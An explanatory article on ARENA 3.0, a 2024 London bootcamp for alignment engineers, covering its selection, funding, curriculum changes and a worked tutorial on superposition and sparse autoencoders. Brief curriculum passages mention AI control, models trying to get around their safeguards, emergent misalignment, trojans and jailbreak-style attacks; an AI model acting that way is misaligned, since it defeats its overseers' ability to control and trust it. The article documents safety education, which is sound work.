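# ARENA 3.0: the January 2024 bootcamp for alignment research engineers

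## What ARENA 3.0 was and how it was run

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Its third run, ARENA 3.0, lasted four weeks at the start of 2024. Eleven people took part, in an office that several AI safety organisations share. The organisers had also announced a full-time virtual version for another 20 to 40 people.

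AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Alignment is the part of it that aims to make a system pursue what its developers intend. A research engineer in this field writes and runs the code behind the experiments. For example, to test whether a language model internally separates true statements from false ones, an engineer might load the model, record the activity inside it as it processes a few thousand sentences, train a small classifier on the recordings, and work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Job titles vary, and in a small organisation the same person may well choose the research question too. In *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, their call for applicants to the third run, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) said the programme aimed to prepare people for full-time careers in this role, at leading organisations or as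 independent researchers.

The same two organisers, O'Rourke and McDougall, had already explained why they thought a bootcamp was needed in *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the 2023 run. They called hands-on engineering experience a "massive bottleneck" for people starting out in AI safety. They argued that university courses lagged far behind the field, and that people who study alone often struggle or lack resources. Their participants had told them that their undergraduate degrees left out the transformer, the network architecture behind modern language models. This is weak evidence, since it comes from people who had already decided they needed a bootcamp. But it is easy to believe that courses lagged in 2023, when much of the interpretability work that ARENA taught was under three years old. The organisers also admitted that jobs at the top safety labs were rare and highly competitive, but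 thought there was enough demand for skilled people to make the programme worthwhile.

### Origins in MLAB and Hilton's curriculum

One of the two main models for ARENA's curriculum was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran in January and August 2022. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Redwood and its co-organiser Lightcone Infrastructure planned a three-week first run for about 20 people. Twenty-eight people attended, according to Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*.

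MLAB participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. They wrote from scratch what an engineer would normally import: an image-recognition network, the optimisation algorithms that train networks, a small clone of part of PyTorch (the standard Python library for deep learning), and the language model GPT-2. Buck Shlegeris, who designed the first curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, argued in the MLAB 2 call that people learn faster if they start by implementing small things in a carefully planned order, because this gives much faster feedback than reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones. ARENA adopted this method and planned to end its third run with the replication of a whole paper. This is compatible with Shlegeris's argument, which was about what should come first.

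The other model for ARENA was a deep learning curriculum by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton, a sequence of papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning large language models. Hilton wrote it for people who were new to deep learning but knew the basics. He warned that most of them would find it hard, especially without a mentor, whereas ARENA had teaching assistants in the room.

The first ARENA had five full-time participants. The second lasted six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, and feedback from each run informed the next. McDougall and O'Rourke described the third as comparable to MLAB but longer, repeating a description from the call for the second, although the difference in length had shrunk to about a week by 2024.

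### Selection

Applications opened on 7 November 2023 and closed on 27 November, six weeks before the start. The organisers interviewed applicants and made offers as applications came in. Applicants filled in a form designed to take about 20 minutes, did a coding assessment, and then had a video interview. McDougall and O'Rourke wanted people who cared about AI safety, programmed well, knew Python, and had roughly a year of university-level applied mathematics. They presented these as guidelines and welcomed anyone from school pupils to graduates. MLAB had asked for nearly the same level of programming and mathematics. Neither bootcamp listed machine learning experience as a requirement.

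The interview covered an applicant's background and interest in AI safety. This mattered because someone who can train a language model and study its internals for safety research can also help a company build a more powerful one. One reader commented under O'Rourke and McDougall's report that ARENA seemed to have "successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers", meaning people who might work on making AI systems more capable. McDougall replied that the organisers had selected strongly for prior familiarity with alignment, particularly in screening and interviews, and had advertised where such people would see it. He was describing the second run, but the third used the same three steps.

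### Four weeks in the office

McDougall and O'Rourke gave two different starting dates in the call. The headline dates are 8 January to 2 February 2024, with a footnote that the first week is optional. The admission criteria, however, asked for people who could be in London for four weeks from 1 January or three weeks from 8 January. Only the headline dates fit the rest of the plan. They include twenty weekdays, enough for four chapters of five days each, and anyone skipping the optional week would arrive on 15 January. The dates in the admission criteria seem to be left over from a draft in which the program began a week earlier. *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, by Li, Hindmarch and Fox, which covers the next run in September 2024, places ARENA 3.0 in the first quarter of 2024, which is consistent with either starting date.

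The office belonged to the London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues describe it in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* as a research centre that supports individual researchers and small organisations. It opened in September 2023, and McDougall had a seat on its advisory board. ARENA shared the office with groups including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, the interpretability company Leap Labs, and BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind the AI Safety Fundamentals courses. The London cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, also worked there. The organisers hoped that participants would argue about research agendas with people from these groups and see what a job in AI safety looks like in practice.

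Most public information about the daily routine comes from the call, so it describes what the organisers intended. Before arriving, participants were to spend one or two days on preparatory reading and exercises. These covered PyTorch, some linear algebra, and einops, a library for rearranging arrays of numbers. They came as a notebook for Google Colab, a service that runs Python code in a web browser.

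The first week taught what neural networks are and how to train them. Participants could skip it if the organisers were confident that they already knew the material. Everyone had to attend the rest of the programme, because the later material builds on the earlier. The remaining weeks were for transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and the paper replication.

The programme normally ran from nine to five, on weekdays only. Participants did the short required reading and worked through structured exercises in pairs. In pair programming, two people work on the same code, usually with one typing while the other checks the work and thinks ahead, and they swap roles periodically. Pairs that got stuck could ask a teaching assistant. McDougall did this job throughout the third run, according to Li, Hindmarch and Fox, whereas the fourth had rotating teaching assistants. The eleven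 participants could form at most about six pairs, so one of the people running the programme was close at hand for all of them.

McDougall and O'Rourke also advertised for assistants who knew a single chapter well, and offered to let people teach the chapters they knew and study the others. They wanted technical support staff too, mainly for the first week, when participants had to set up the remote machines that would run their code.

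Participants had more choice over their work as the program went on. In the transformers chapter, those who finished the core exercises could choose from a large set of additional ones. In the last week, each participant chose a paper to replicate or, if they preferred, a well-defined project. Weekends were free apart from possible discussion groups and social events, and the office was open 24 hours a day.

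### The virtual version

In his spring 2023 call for participants in the second run, McDougall told people hoping to take part remotely that he could not guarantee support and did not think studying online would compare with attending in person. Many people studied the material online anyway. By the time of the report on that run, ARENA's Slack group had over 300 members. In November the organisers announced a virtual programme, which BlueDot was to host on the platform it used for its own courses.

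The two versions were to follow the same week-by-week structure, with these differences:

| | In person | Virtual |
|---|---|---|
| Expected participants | 10–15 | 20–40 |
| Admission | Same form and assessments, higher bar | Same form and assessments |
| Attendance | Compulsory after the first week | Full time, but with room to miss a session |
| Computing | Organisers supply it | Google Colab, with paid subscriptions refunded |
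| Help and feedback | Teaching assistants in the room | Code handed in daily, comments on request |
| Meeting people | Shared office with safety researchers | Online pairing, discussion groups and office hours |

Virtual days were to start with a 15-to-60-minute lecture on the ideas behind that day's exercises. When a reader asked how many hours a week the course would take, someone who had taken it in the second run said it had taken more than 40, and McDougall confirmed that he expected full-time participation.

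McDougall and O'Rourke still assumed that people at home would get through less. So they marked which exercises were essential and which could be skipped, and made each day depend as little as possible on the one before, so that missing a day would not put anyone permanently behind. They acknowledged that this had limits, since nobody can do the rest of the transformers chapter without first building a transformer. Pair programming was optional online, but they urged people to do it and considered it almost essential.

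The exercises probably work almost as well on a home computer, since each had a Colab version, but the office is harder to replace. Li, Hindmarch and Fox asked participants in the fourth run, all of them in London, for the most valuable thing they had gained, and the most common answer was meeting talented and like-minded people. The organisers offered virtual participants short visits to LISA, which would have helped those who lived near London.

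Only the plan for a virtual cohort is documented, so it is unclear whether it ran. Li, Hindmarch and Fox give 11 participants for ARENA 3.0 and 33 for the fourth run. They describe the 33 as in-person participants, so the 11 are almost certainly the London group, which would put it at the low end of the expected 10 to 15. Their list of differences between the two runs does not mention a virtual cohort, and no figures for virtual enrolment or completion seem to be public. The organisers may have dropped the virtual cohort or run it without publicity, but it did not become a permanent part of ARENA. *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants*, for the January 2026 run, offers an in-person programme at LISA.

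### Costs and funding

Participants in London paid nothing for the course and received no stipend. The organisers offered each participant £500 towards travel, £1,000 towards housing, and up to £500 for a visa if they needed one, along with meals and a desk. For the second run, McDougall had planned stipends of roughly $3,000 to $4,500 per person over six weeks, from which participants would pay for their own accommodation. Four weeks of rent in London can easily exceed £1,000, and the lack of a stipend would have mattered to someone giving up a month's salary.

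The reason was money. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that the 2023 run had been quite expensive and that they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget. Part of their plan was to move to LISA, where a desk would cost less than in the previous office.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for at least some of it. Its grant page, as it stood in May 2024, lists a recommended grant to ARENA of £100,000, worth $127,350 at the time. The page has no date, but Open Philanthropy's announcement of its next grant to ARENA mentions its "November 2023 support", which must be this one. Open Philanthropy did not specify which run the money was for, but a grant in the same month as the call was presumably meant at least partly for the third. The travel, housing and visa payments for eleven people come to at most £22,000, so most of a £100,000 budget would have gone on other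 things, such as staff, food and computing.

Open Philanthropy had recommended nearly three times as much for the second run as it did in the November grant. In May 2023 it recommended $146,165 for ARENA through the charity AI Safety Support, as Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) records, and another $223,569 to the AI company Conjecture, which was to host the programme. The comparison somewhat understates support for the third run, because Open Philanthropy was also funding that run's office. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* puts the office funding at £640,000 over two years.

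## How the curriculum changed from 2023 to 2024

ARENA 3.0 had ten fewer working days than the previous run, so the organisers had to decide what to drop as well as what to improve. The table compares its chapters with those of the second and fourth runs, with lengths in weekdays.

| | ARENA 2.0 (May–June 2023) | ARENA 3.0 (January–February 2024) | ARENA 4.0 (September–October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
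| Chapter 0 | Fundamentals, 5 days | Fundamentals, 5 days | Fundamentals, 5 days |
| Chapter 1 | Transformers and mechanistic interpretability, 8 days | Transformers and interpretability, 5 days | Transformers and interpretability, 5 days |
| Chapter 2 | Reinforcement learning, 7 days | Reinforcement learning, 5 days | Reinforcement learning, 5 days |
| Chapter 3 | Training at Scale, 4 days | Paper replications, 5 days | Model evaluation, 5 days |
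| Chapter 4 | Capstone projects, 6 days | None | Capstone project, 5 days |
| Total | 30 days | 20 days | 25 days |

The lengths for the third run are those planned in the ARENA 3.0 call, so the actual lengths may have differed slightly. For 2023, McDougall had planned nine days of interpretability and six of reinforcement learning, but O'Rourke and McDougall later reported that interpretability had taken eight days and reinforcement learning seven.

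In every run, Chapter 1 covered the transformer and mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Chapter 2 was always reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well. Only Chapter 3 changed subject with every run.

Of the ten days cut, four came from Training at Scale, three from interpretability, two from reinforcement learning and one from the final project. The organisers did not attribute the shorter programme to a single cause, but cost is the obvious candidate. Their report on the expensive 2023 run had already outlined an ideal four-week curriculum.

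### The 2023 ratings and the end of Training at Scale

The sixteen people who answered the 2023 exit survey rated the interpretability chapter well above reinforcement learning and Training at Scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, interpretability had a median score of 9 both for being intellectually challenging and for being well structured. The other two chapters each had a median of 7 for challenge. For structure, reinforcement learning had a median of 6 and Training at Scale had 5, though a one-point gap means little with so few respondents.

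Training at Scale was a short introduction to training models too big or too slow to train on one machine. It covered GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic) and ways to divide work among them. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of a single layer. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU runs its own group of layers and passes its results to the next GPU.

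Some participants who had come to learn about this, or about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), told O'Rourke and McDougall that they had learned a little but wanted a deeper understanding. They would have preferred to build things from first principles, because the ready-made libraries they used hid important details. In RLHF, for example, developers typically train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Someone who calls a library's training function can watch the score go up without learning how the penalty enters the calculation, or what goes wrong when it is too weak.

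The organisers attributed much of the drop in ratings to fewer people having tested the last two chapters before the run. This is plausible, since McDougall was still advertising for people to help design parts of these chapters about a month before the 2023 run started.

Reinforcement learning stayed in the programme, and the organisers promised more work from scratch. They dropped the Training at Scale chapter and planned to move its most crucial parts into other chapters, without specifying which parts. The chapter had the worst structure score, but participants found its material hard to learn elsewhere, which was a reason to keep it. Most gave a rating of 8 out of 10 for being unable to learn it without ARENA, the same as for interpretability.

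That could have been a reason to repair it, but RLHF has a better claim to a place in a short safety course because it is a method for making language models behave as their developers intend. The *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, by Li, Hindmarch and Fox, called it the dominant alignment method in use.

### More interpretability in less time

O'Rourke and McDougall were also unhappy that mechanistic interpretability had taken up so much of the time spent on alignment topics. They had good reasons for focusing on it, since it gives researchers quick feedback, needs little computing power or prior knowledge, and has many open problems. But they suspected that newcomers were drawn to it partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it, and they thought ARENA could do the same for other subfields.

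Their first response was to widen Chapter 1 to include what they called "model internals", meaning techniques that use a network's internal activity without necessarily explaining it. The ARENA 3.0 call mentions two such techniques. One is activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs. In a common version, the researcher records the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one recording from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activity as it processes new text. If the prompts differ in sentiment, for example, the output may become more positive.

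The other technique, discovering latent knowledge, looks for a pattern in the network's activity that tracks whether a statement is true. It needs no labelled examples because it uses the fact that a statement and its negation should get opposite answers. Both techniques could matter for safety even if nobody fully understands the network. A participant in the second run had already tried something similar for a capstone project, looking for "truth directions" in a version of GPT-2.

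McDougall and O'Rourke described the new chapter as much more extensive, though it was three days shorter. They could add material while cutting days because participants only had to do the core exercises. The optional ones covered topics such as model editing, circuit discovery and grokking (the sudden jump from memorising training examples to generalising from them).

Even so, time was tight. The new call offered optional two-day projects towards the end of a five-day chapter, so participants who did one would have had to finish the chapter's core in about three days. In a comment under the 2023 call, McDougall had estimated the core of the old eight-day chapter at four days. One of the new projects was on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

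Adding topics to Chapter 1 did little to make the course more balanced. The chapter took up 27% of the programme in 2023 and 25% in the plan for 2024, and the new topics were still about what goes on inside a model. The organisers left most other alignment topics to the reading and the final week.

### Smaller changes to the first weeks

The organisers added two kinds of network that generate new data to the first week. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to make fake data, such as images, and the other to tell the fakes from real data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code, and can then make new examples from new codes. To make room, the organisers removed material they considered less essential, such as array strides, which describe how a program steps through an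 array in the computer's memory.

The first week's topics in 2023 also included PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles much of the training code. The 2024 list leaves it out. The organisers did not comment on this change, but it fits with what participants had said about libraries.

The reading programme needed more work. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted that the reading groups and talks in 2023 had been less organised than they wanted, and that they had lacked a clear idea of what to discuss. For the next run, they matched each week's readings to the exercises. The readings for the RLHF exercises, for instance, gave participants a reason to ask what RLHF might get wrong while they implemented it. These readings would cover reward misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designers want, and iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for supervising a strong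 AI system with the help of many copies of a weaker one.

The organisers had also noticed that more people than expected came out of the 2023 run interested in governance. They considered adding reading groups on governance papers, but the plan for the third run does not include any.

### Replications in place of capstones

The organisers replaced the final week's capstone projects with paper replications. This change is harder to explain from the feedback, because the 2023 capstones had "significantly exceeded" the organisers' expectations and several participants continued theirs long after the programme ended.

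O'Rourke and McDougall did not say why they made the switch, but two of their other plans suggest possible reasons. They wanted better ways to judge final projects, including how well participants understood the subject and whether others could reproduce the results. A replication makes part of this easier because there is a published result to compare with. They also wanted to use the final week to cover other alignment agendas, including adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. After three weeks of training, participants can probably replicate a paper on an unfamiliar subject more easily than they can come up with an original question about it.

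The two formats differed less than their names suggest. Participants in the third run could extend the results they replicated, or do a project instead. The fourth run went back to capstones, but one example in ARENA's call for that run was to apply the method of the indirect object identification paper to other circuits, which is close to an extended replication. In the same call, ARENA still told applicants that they would spend the last week replicating a paper, and that sentence was still in the call for the ninth run in 2026.

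### The subfields held back in 2023

In an appendix to the ARENA 2.0 report, the organisers named three subfields that they wanted to teach eventually but would leave out of the third run, except as options for the replication week:

- Adversarial attacks and trojans. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model misbehave, such as a string of characters that gets a chatbot to answer a harmful request. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.
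- Evaluations, or evals, which test what a model can do or tends to do.
- Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves.

They said they waited because they wanted to work more closely with experts in these areas, and because they worried that good, widely available teaching material on any of them might help capabilities research.

The first reason fits what happened in 2023, when the less tested chapters got the lowest ratings. The second is harder to apply consistently. ARENA publishes its exercises, and by then more than 2,800 people had visited the site that hosted them. The exercises already taught people to build and train transformers, which is at least as useful for capabilities research as knowing how to attack them. The worry is perhaps strongest for evaluations, because testing what a model can do often means writing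 software that helps it do more.

### Why evaluations came in for September 2024

ARENA first ran a full week on evaluations in September 2024, so the January 2024 participants did not take it. Readers may mistake it for part of the January course because the code repository is still called ARENA_3.0, even though it now holds the material for later runs.

A reader of the ARENA 4.0 call asked why the organisers had chosen evaluations. Chloe Li, who led the fourth run, replied that the field was important and growing fast, and that progress was urgent. She said jobs were increasing quickly, both in technical work at AI labs and in governance, so people with these skills could contribute to safety right away. She also considered the many ways to produce false or misleading results an especially important reason to have a good curriculum.

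This last argument is the most specific to evaluations, which can go wrong without any error message. If the questions were in the model's training data, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. If the prompt is confusing, or the model lacks a tool it needs, a low score may hide a dangerous ability. A company or government that relies on the result could release a model it should have held back. Learning to distrust the scores takes longer than learning to send questions to a language model, which someone can do in an afternoon.

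Li, Hindmarch and Fox added in the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* that they knew of no high-quality teaching material on safety evaluations. Neither explanation mentions the earlier worry about helping capabilities research. The organisers may have decided that the need outweighed the risk.

The new week started with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm and what to measure to predict it. Participants then used language models to generate multiple-choice questions and ran the tests with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They also built and learned to evaluate agents, which are language models that take actions with software tools. The call listed evaluations as Chapter 3, but Li's team taught them before reinforcement learning. The seventh run, in January 2026, had reinforcement learning first.

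### The curriculum in 2026

The outline from September 2024 is still in place. ARENA's call for its ninth run, planned for October and November 2026, lists an optional week of fundamentals, then a week each for transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations, and a capstone project. The first week's topics, including GANs and VAEs, are the same as in the call for the third run, and ARENA still offers to teach people to use "GPT-3 and 4" to speed up their learning.

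The later weeks have changed much more. ARENA's report on its seventh run describes the "biggest ever expansion" of the material, completed just after that run. It explains that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months.

McDougall wrote a new chapter called Alignment Science, with five sets of exercises that take one or two days each. One covers emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Another covers the science of misalignment, including checking whether apparent misbehaviour has a more innocent explanation. The other three cover the reasoning that models write out before they answer, the "psychology" of language models, and investigator agents, which are AI systems that probe other models for bad behaviour.

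The interpretability chapter kept the sparse autoencoder exercises from earlier runs and added linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about that activity. Attribution graphs trace how internal features influence one another as the model produces an output.

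According to ARENA's report on its eighth run, David Quarel wrote new material on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The call for the ninth run adds two methods that reduce the computing resources this training needs. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, so it needs no separate network to estimate how good an answer should be. James Hindmarch wrote exercises on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its safeguards.

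All this has made the shortage of time worse. The Alignment Science exercises alone would take five to ten days, but according to the call for the ninth run, work of this kind shares a week with transformers and interpretability. Some participants in the eighth run, in May and June 2026, reported that they and others had got through only about half of the intended interpretability material. One asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, although 9 of the 26 participants chose that week as their favourite, more than chose any other.

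Participants most often wanted the curriculum to add workflows for coding with AI agents, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight, and deeper coverage of AI control. Red teaming overlaps with the adversarial attacks that the organisers had held back in 2023, and the material on investigator agents already covers some of it. Scalable oversight was on the 2023 list, but the ninth run's outline still has no topic devoted to it.

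## How the exercises teach: the example of superposition

McDougall wrote or assembled much of ARENA's interpretability material. He turned research into exercises in much the same way each time, starting from code that already ran. The superposition exercises started from a notebook that the AI company Anthropic had released with a paper, and those on indirect object identification from a demonstration by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose tutorials underlie several parts of the chapter.

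He then replicates the core result himself, usually over one intense weekend, borrowing code wherever he can. When he doesn't understand something, he works it out and writes down the explanation for himself. These notes later become the text that participants read.

After that he goes back through the notebook and splits it into tasks. He asks what he had to understand to write each piece of code, and tries to make each exercise test one of those ideas. The places where he got stuck usually become hints. He also likes to end a section with a plot or some output from a language model, because that is more satisfying than passing a test.

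Path patching shows why the splitting matters. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, replaces the signal one component sends to another in the first run with the same connection's signal from the second, and sees how much the answer changes. While replicating the indirect object identification paper, McDougall found that the technique had many variants, some complicated. So the first exercise covers only the simplest, in which the signal goes directly from a component to the model's final internal state.

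He prefers topics that teach some theory and some coding and need little computing power. Outside the introductory material, he also wants the topic to be an active area of research. This is one reason he left out causal tracing, which he considered influential but no longer very active. He also thought it would be unsatisfying to implement, since it requires carefully following an exact algorithm and contains few distinct ideas. The obvious network to practise on was a small one that checks whether brackets balance, but Redwood Research's published work on it was very long and depended on that network's peculiarities.

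These details suggest he meant causal scrubbing, Redwood's procedure for testing an explanation of a network. It swaps in activity from other inputs, and the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. Causal tracing usually refers to a different technique, used to find where a model stores facts.

Sparse autoencoders easily met his standard for active research. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which presented Anthropic's main results on them, was published on 4 October 2023. According to his repository *sae-exercises-mats*, McDougall had exercises ready before the end of the year and added them to superposition exercises from the 2023 run. He was still improving them on 20 December, less than three weeks before ARENA 3.0 began.

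*Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* (McDougall, 2023) divides the material into seven sets and marks which ones depend on which. Participants fill in missing functions, run tests on them, and look at solutions in a second notebook when they are stuck. The fifth set instead has a single exercise, with a lot of guidance, in which participants replicate a paper on how networks go from memorising their training data to generalising.

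### Five features in two dimensions

A network's internal state at any point is a list of numbers. Researchers often find that a meaningful property of the input, which they call a feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer of 512 neurons could hold at most 512 features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles.

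Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show this happening. Its input x is a list of feature strengths. Each feature is absent (zero) most of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and the network then tries to rebuild the original list from h:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

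Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of numbers called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features counting more.

Suppose there are five equally important features and h has only two numbers, so each feature has an arrow in the plane. If the features are rare enough, the best arrangement has the arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. For arrows of length 1, each entry of WᵀW is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is 1 for an arrow with itself, about 0.31 for neighbours and about −0.81 for arrows two places apart.

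If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, WᵀWx is therefore about (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so the other four numbers are interference. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. A bias of −0.31 on every feature brings the two neighbours to zero as well. The output is then (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), with the right feature active but at less than its true strength.

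Trained networks make up for this by lengthening the arrows. To bring 0.69 back up to 1 and still cancel the neighbours, the arrows must be about 1.2 long and the bias about −0.45. With these numbers, though, a feature at half strength would come out at 0.28. No single setting is right for every strength, so training produces a compromise.

Without the ReLU, the negative interference would count as error too. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With two dimensions, it represents only the two most important features.

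### When two features are active together

The arithmetic above works because only one feature was active. This table uses the same unit-length arrows and bias of −0.31, with each active feature at strength 1.

| Active features | WᵀWx | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | (1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
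| 1 and 3 (two places apart) | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50) | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) |

The two neighbours come out at 1 only because each adds 0.31 to the other, which happens to cancel the bias. The network's estimate of feature 1 has gone from 0.69 to 1 although feature 1 itself has not changed. With the longer arrows, which reconstruct a single feature correctly, the two neighbours come out at 1.45 each.

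The network does worse when features 1 and 3 are present together, because it recovers neither and outputs feature 2, which is absent. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2. This makes h identical to what feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.62, so no method could distinguish the two cases from h.

Superposition is worthwhile because such collisions can be rare. Elhage and colleagues got their regular pentagon when each feature was active 5% of the time. At that rate, about 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each feature were active half the time, only 16% would, and the network would do better by representing only some of the features.

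The pentagon also shows what McDougall meant by an exercise that tests one idea. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as the share of a dimension that it gets to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's arrow and Ŵᵢ is the same arrow scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²), or 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension and the five together use exactly two. In Anthropic's notebook, this calculation was inside a plotting function, where a reader could run it without noticing. McDougall made it a separate exercise. The calculation is more useful in larger models, where nobody can look at the arrows directly.

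### Recovering the features

In the toy model, participants know what the features are because they generated them. Someone studying a real network has only its internal activity, and must work out which directions the network uses to represent features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find those directions. Researchers at Conjecture had already shown on artificial data that a very simple version could recover the true features.

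In the sixth set of exercises, participants train one on the toy model's hidden numbers h. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an estimate ĥ:

f = ReLU(E(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, a and c are biases, and each column of D is a direction that the autoencoder proposes as a feature. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

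‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

over many examples. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty λ times the sum of the strengths in f, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each example with few features. The columns of D must have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D.

The penalty is necessary because two numbers can be written as a combination of five arrows in infinitely many ways. When feature 1 is active at strength 1, the autoencoder could reconstruct h perfectly by using features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each, but the penalty would be 3.24λ instead of the λ for using feature 1. Here the combination with the smallest penalty is the true one, but it isn't always. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, the combination with the smallest penalty is feature 2 alone at 0.62, which is the same mistake the toy model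 makes.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate a feature's strength. Even with the right direction, the total loss is lowest when the estimate is 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed controlling sparsity directly by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each example.

Participants also have to deal with dead neurons, which are autoencoder neurons that no example activates. A dead neuron outputs zero, and small changes to its weights still give zero, so training gets no signal about how to improve it. If an autoencoder has five neurons for five features and one dies, the features can no longer each have their own neuron.

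Bricken and colleagues revived such neurons by resampling them. At four points during training, they looked for neurons that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps. For each one they picked an example at random, favouring those on which the autoencoder had a high loss, and pointed the neuron in that example's direction. They set its encoder weights low so that it would fire only weakly at first and not disturb the others. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if they did it too often.

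In the toy model, the examples that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly are likely to contain the missing feature, so resampling tends to point the dead neuron toward that feature. Participants train several autoencoders side by side, and McDougall's animation of the result shows each one learning all five features.

Resampling may be a workaround for a simpler problem. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces dead features to a few internal dimensions that have large values on every input, and reports that subtracting the average activity before training eliminates the dead features. Bricken and colleagues had already subtracted a learned bias that started at a kind of average and still got dead features, so they may have other causes.

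### From the toy model to a transformer

The last set of exercises moves to a language model. Bricken and colleagues had studied a single-layer transformer whose main block had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of those neurons' activity. Nanda replicated the core results on a similar open model and released two trained autoencoders with a tutorial, which McDougall used as the basis for this set.

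Participants therefore start with an autoencoder already trained on a language model, instead of having to train one. They try to work out what its features mean by looking at the text that activates a feature most strongly and the words it makes more likely. One feature responds to an opening bracket after code that uses Django, a Python library for building websites, and makes "django" more likely as the next word.

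There is no list of true features to check against here. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working. When they had a language model explain features and then scored the explanations, features from a transformer with random weights got a higher median score than those from the trained one. Many of the random network's features responded to a single word or word fragment, which made them easy to describe. More than half of the features in Nanda's autoencoder hardly ever fired. Nearly all of these were the same feature, which he couldn't interpret.

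This makes the last set the closest to real research, although McDougall still chose the question and the tools. A pair that finds the Django feature has to decide how many examples would be convincing and what else could explain them.

### Sparse autoencoders since 2024

In January 2024 this was some of the newest material in interpretability. It now reads as an introduction to sparse autoencoders, a method whose limits are much better known. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including McDougall, tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training data. Linear probes did better and took little compute. The team decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

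*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks, but did not rule out other uses. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so the best remaining use for sparse autoencoders is probably finding things nobody has thought to label.

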